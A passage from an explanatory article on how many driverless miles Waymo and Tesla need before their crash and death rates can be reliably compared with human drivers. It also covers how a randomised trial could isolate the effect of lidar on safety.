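To have 95% confidence that the rate is lower, that chance must be no more than 5%. The exponent must then be about −3, which makes *m* 275 million miles. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, made this calculation well known in 2016. With Waymo's human crash rates for the streets where it drives, the same method gives much shorter distances for less serious crashes.

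| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without any needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo reached 271 million miles in June. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco had hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Because of that death, Waymo needs about 435 million miles before its death rate can be compared reliably with that of human drivers, even if the robotaxi did nothing wrong. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to report deaths separately. Tesla's two million driverless miles to September are less than 1% of the distance needed.

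### Do the rates show that lidar matters?

Waymo's cars have lidar and a much better-documented record, but that record doesn't show that lidar is the reason for their results. The two fleets also differ in their maps, checking software and experience, serve different districts at different hours and speeds, and give their remote staff different jobs. Any of these differences could explain a gap in results, even if both companies had published perfect figures.

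Some of Waymo's advantage over people probably has little to do with lidar. Its cars obey speed limits and are never drunk or distracted, and the same can be true of a camera-only car. Injury crashes at junctions have nearly disappeared for Waymo's cars, which fits this explanation, although lidar may also help a car notice that another driver is about to run a red light.

A test that isolates the effect of lidar would need identical cars on the same streets, with the same maps, speed rules and remote help. Half of the cars, chosen at random, would drive with cameras alone, using a network designed and trained for cameras.

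A test of cars with and without lidar would need about 34 million miles per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the injury crash rate, assuming the cars with lidar have Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so it could cover both groups' miles in about four months. Detecting a 25% increase with the same probability would require about 420 million miles per group, which would take the fleet four years.

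Testing this on the public would also mean knowingly running taxis without a sensor that might prevent injuries. Putting a person at the wheel would reduce the danger but bring back the problem of supervised figures. It would be safer to let every car drive with all its sensors while camera-only software processed the same scenes without controlling the car. Engineers could then use the lidar recordings to count the hazards that the software missed until it was too late to stop. However, this would not test whether the camera-only software could recover from its own steering mistakes, which Hotz's first network failed to do.
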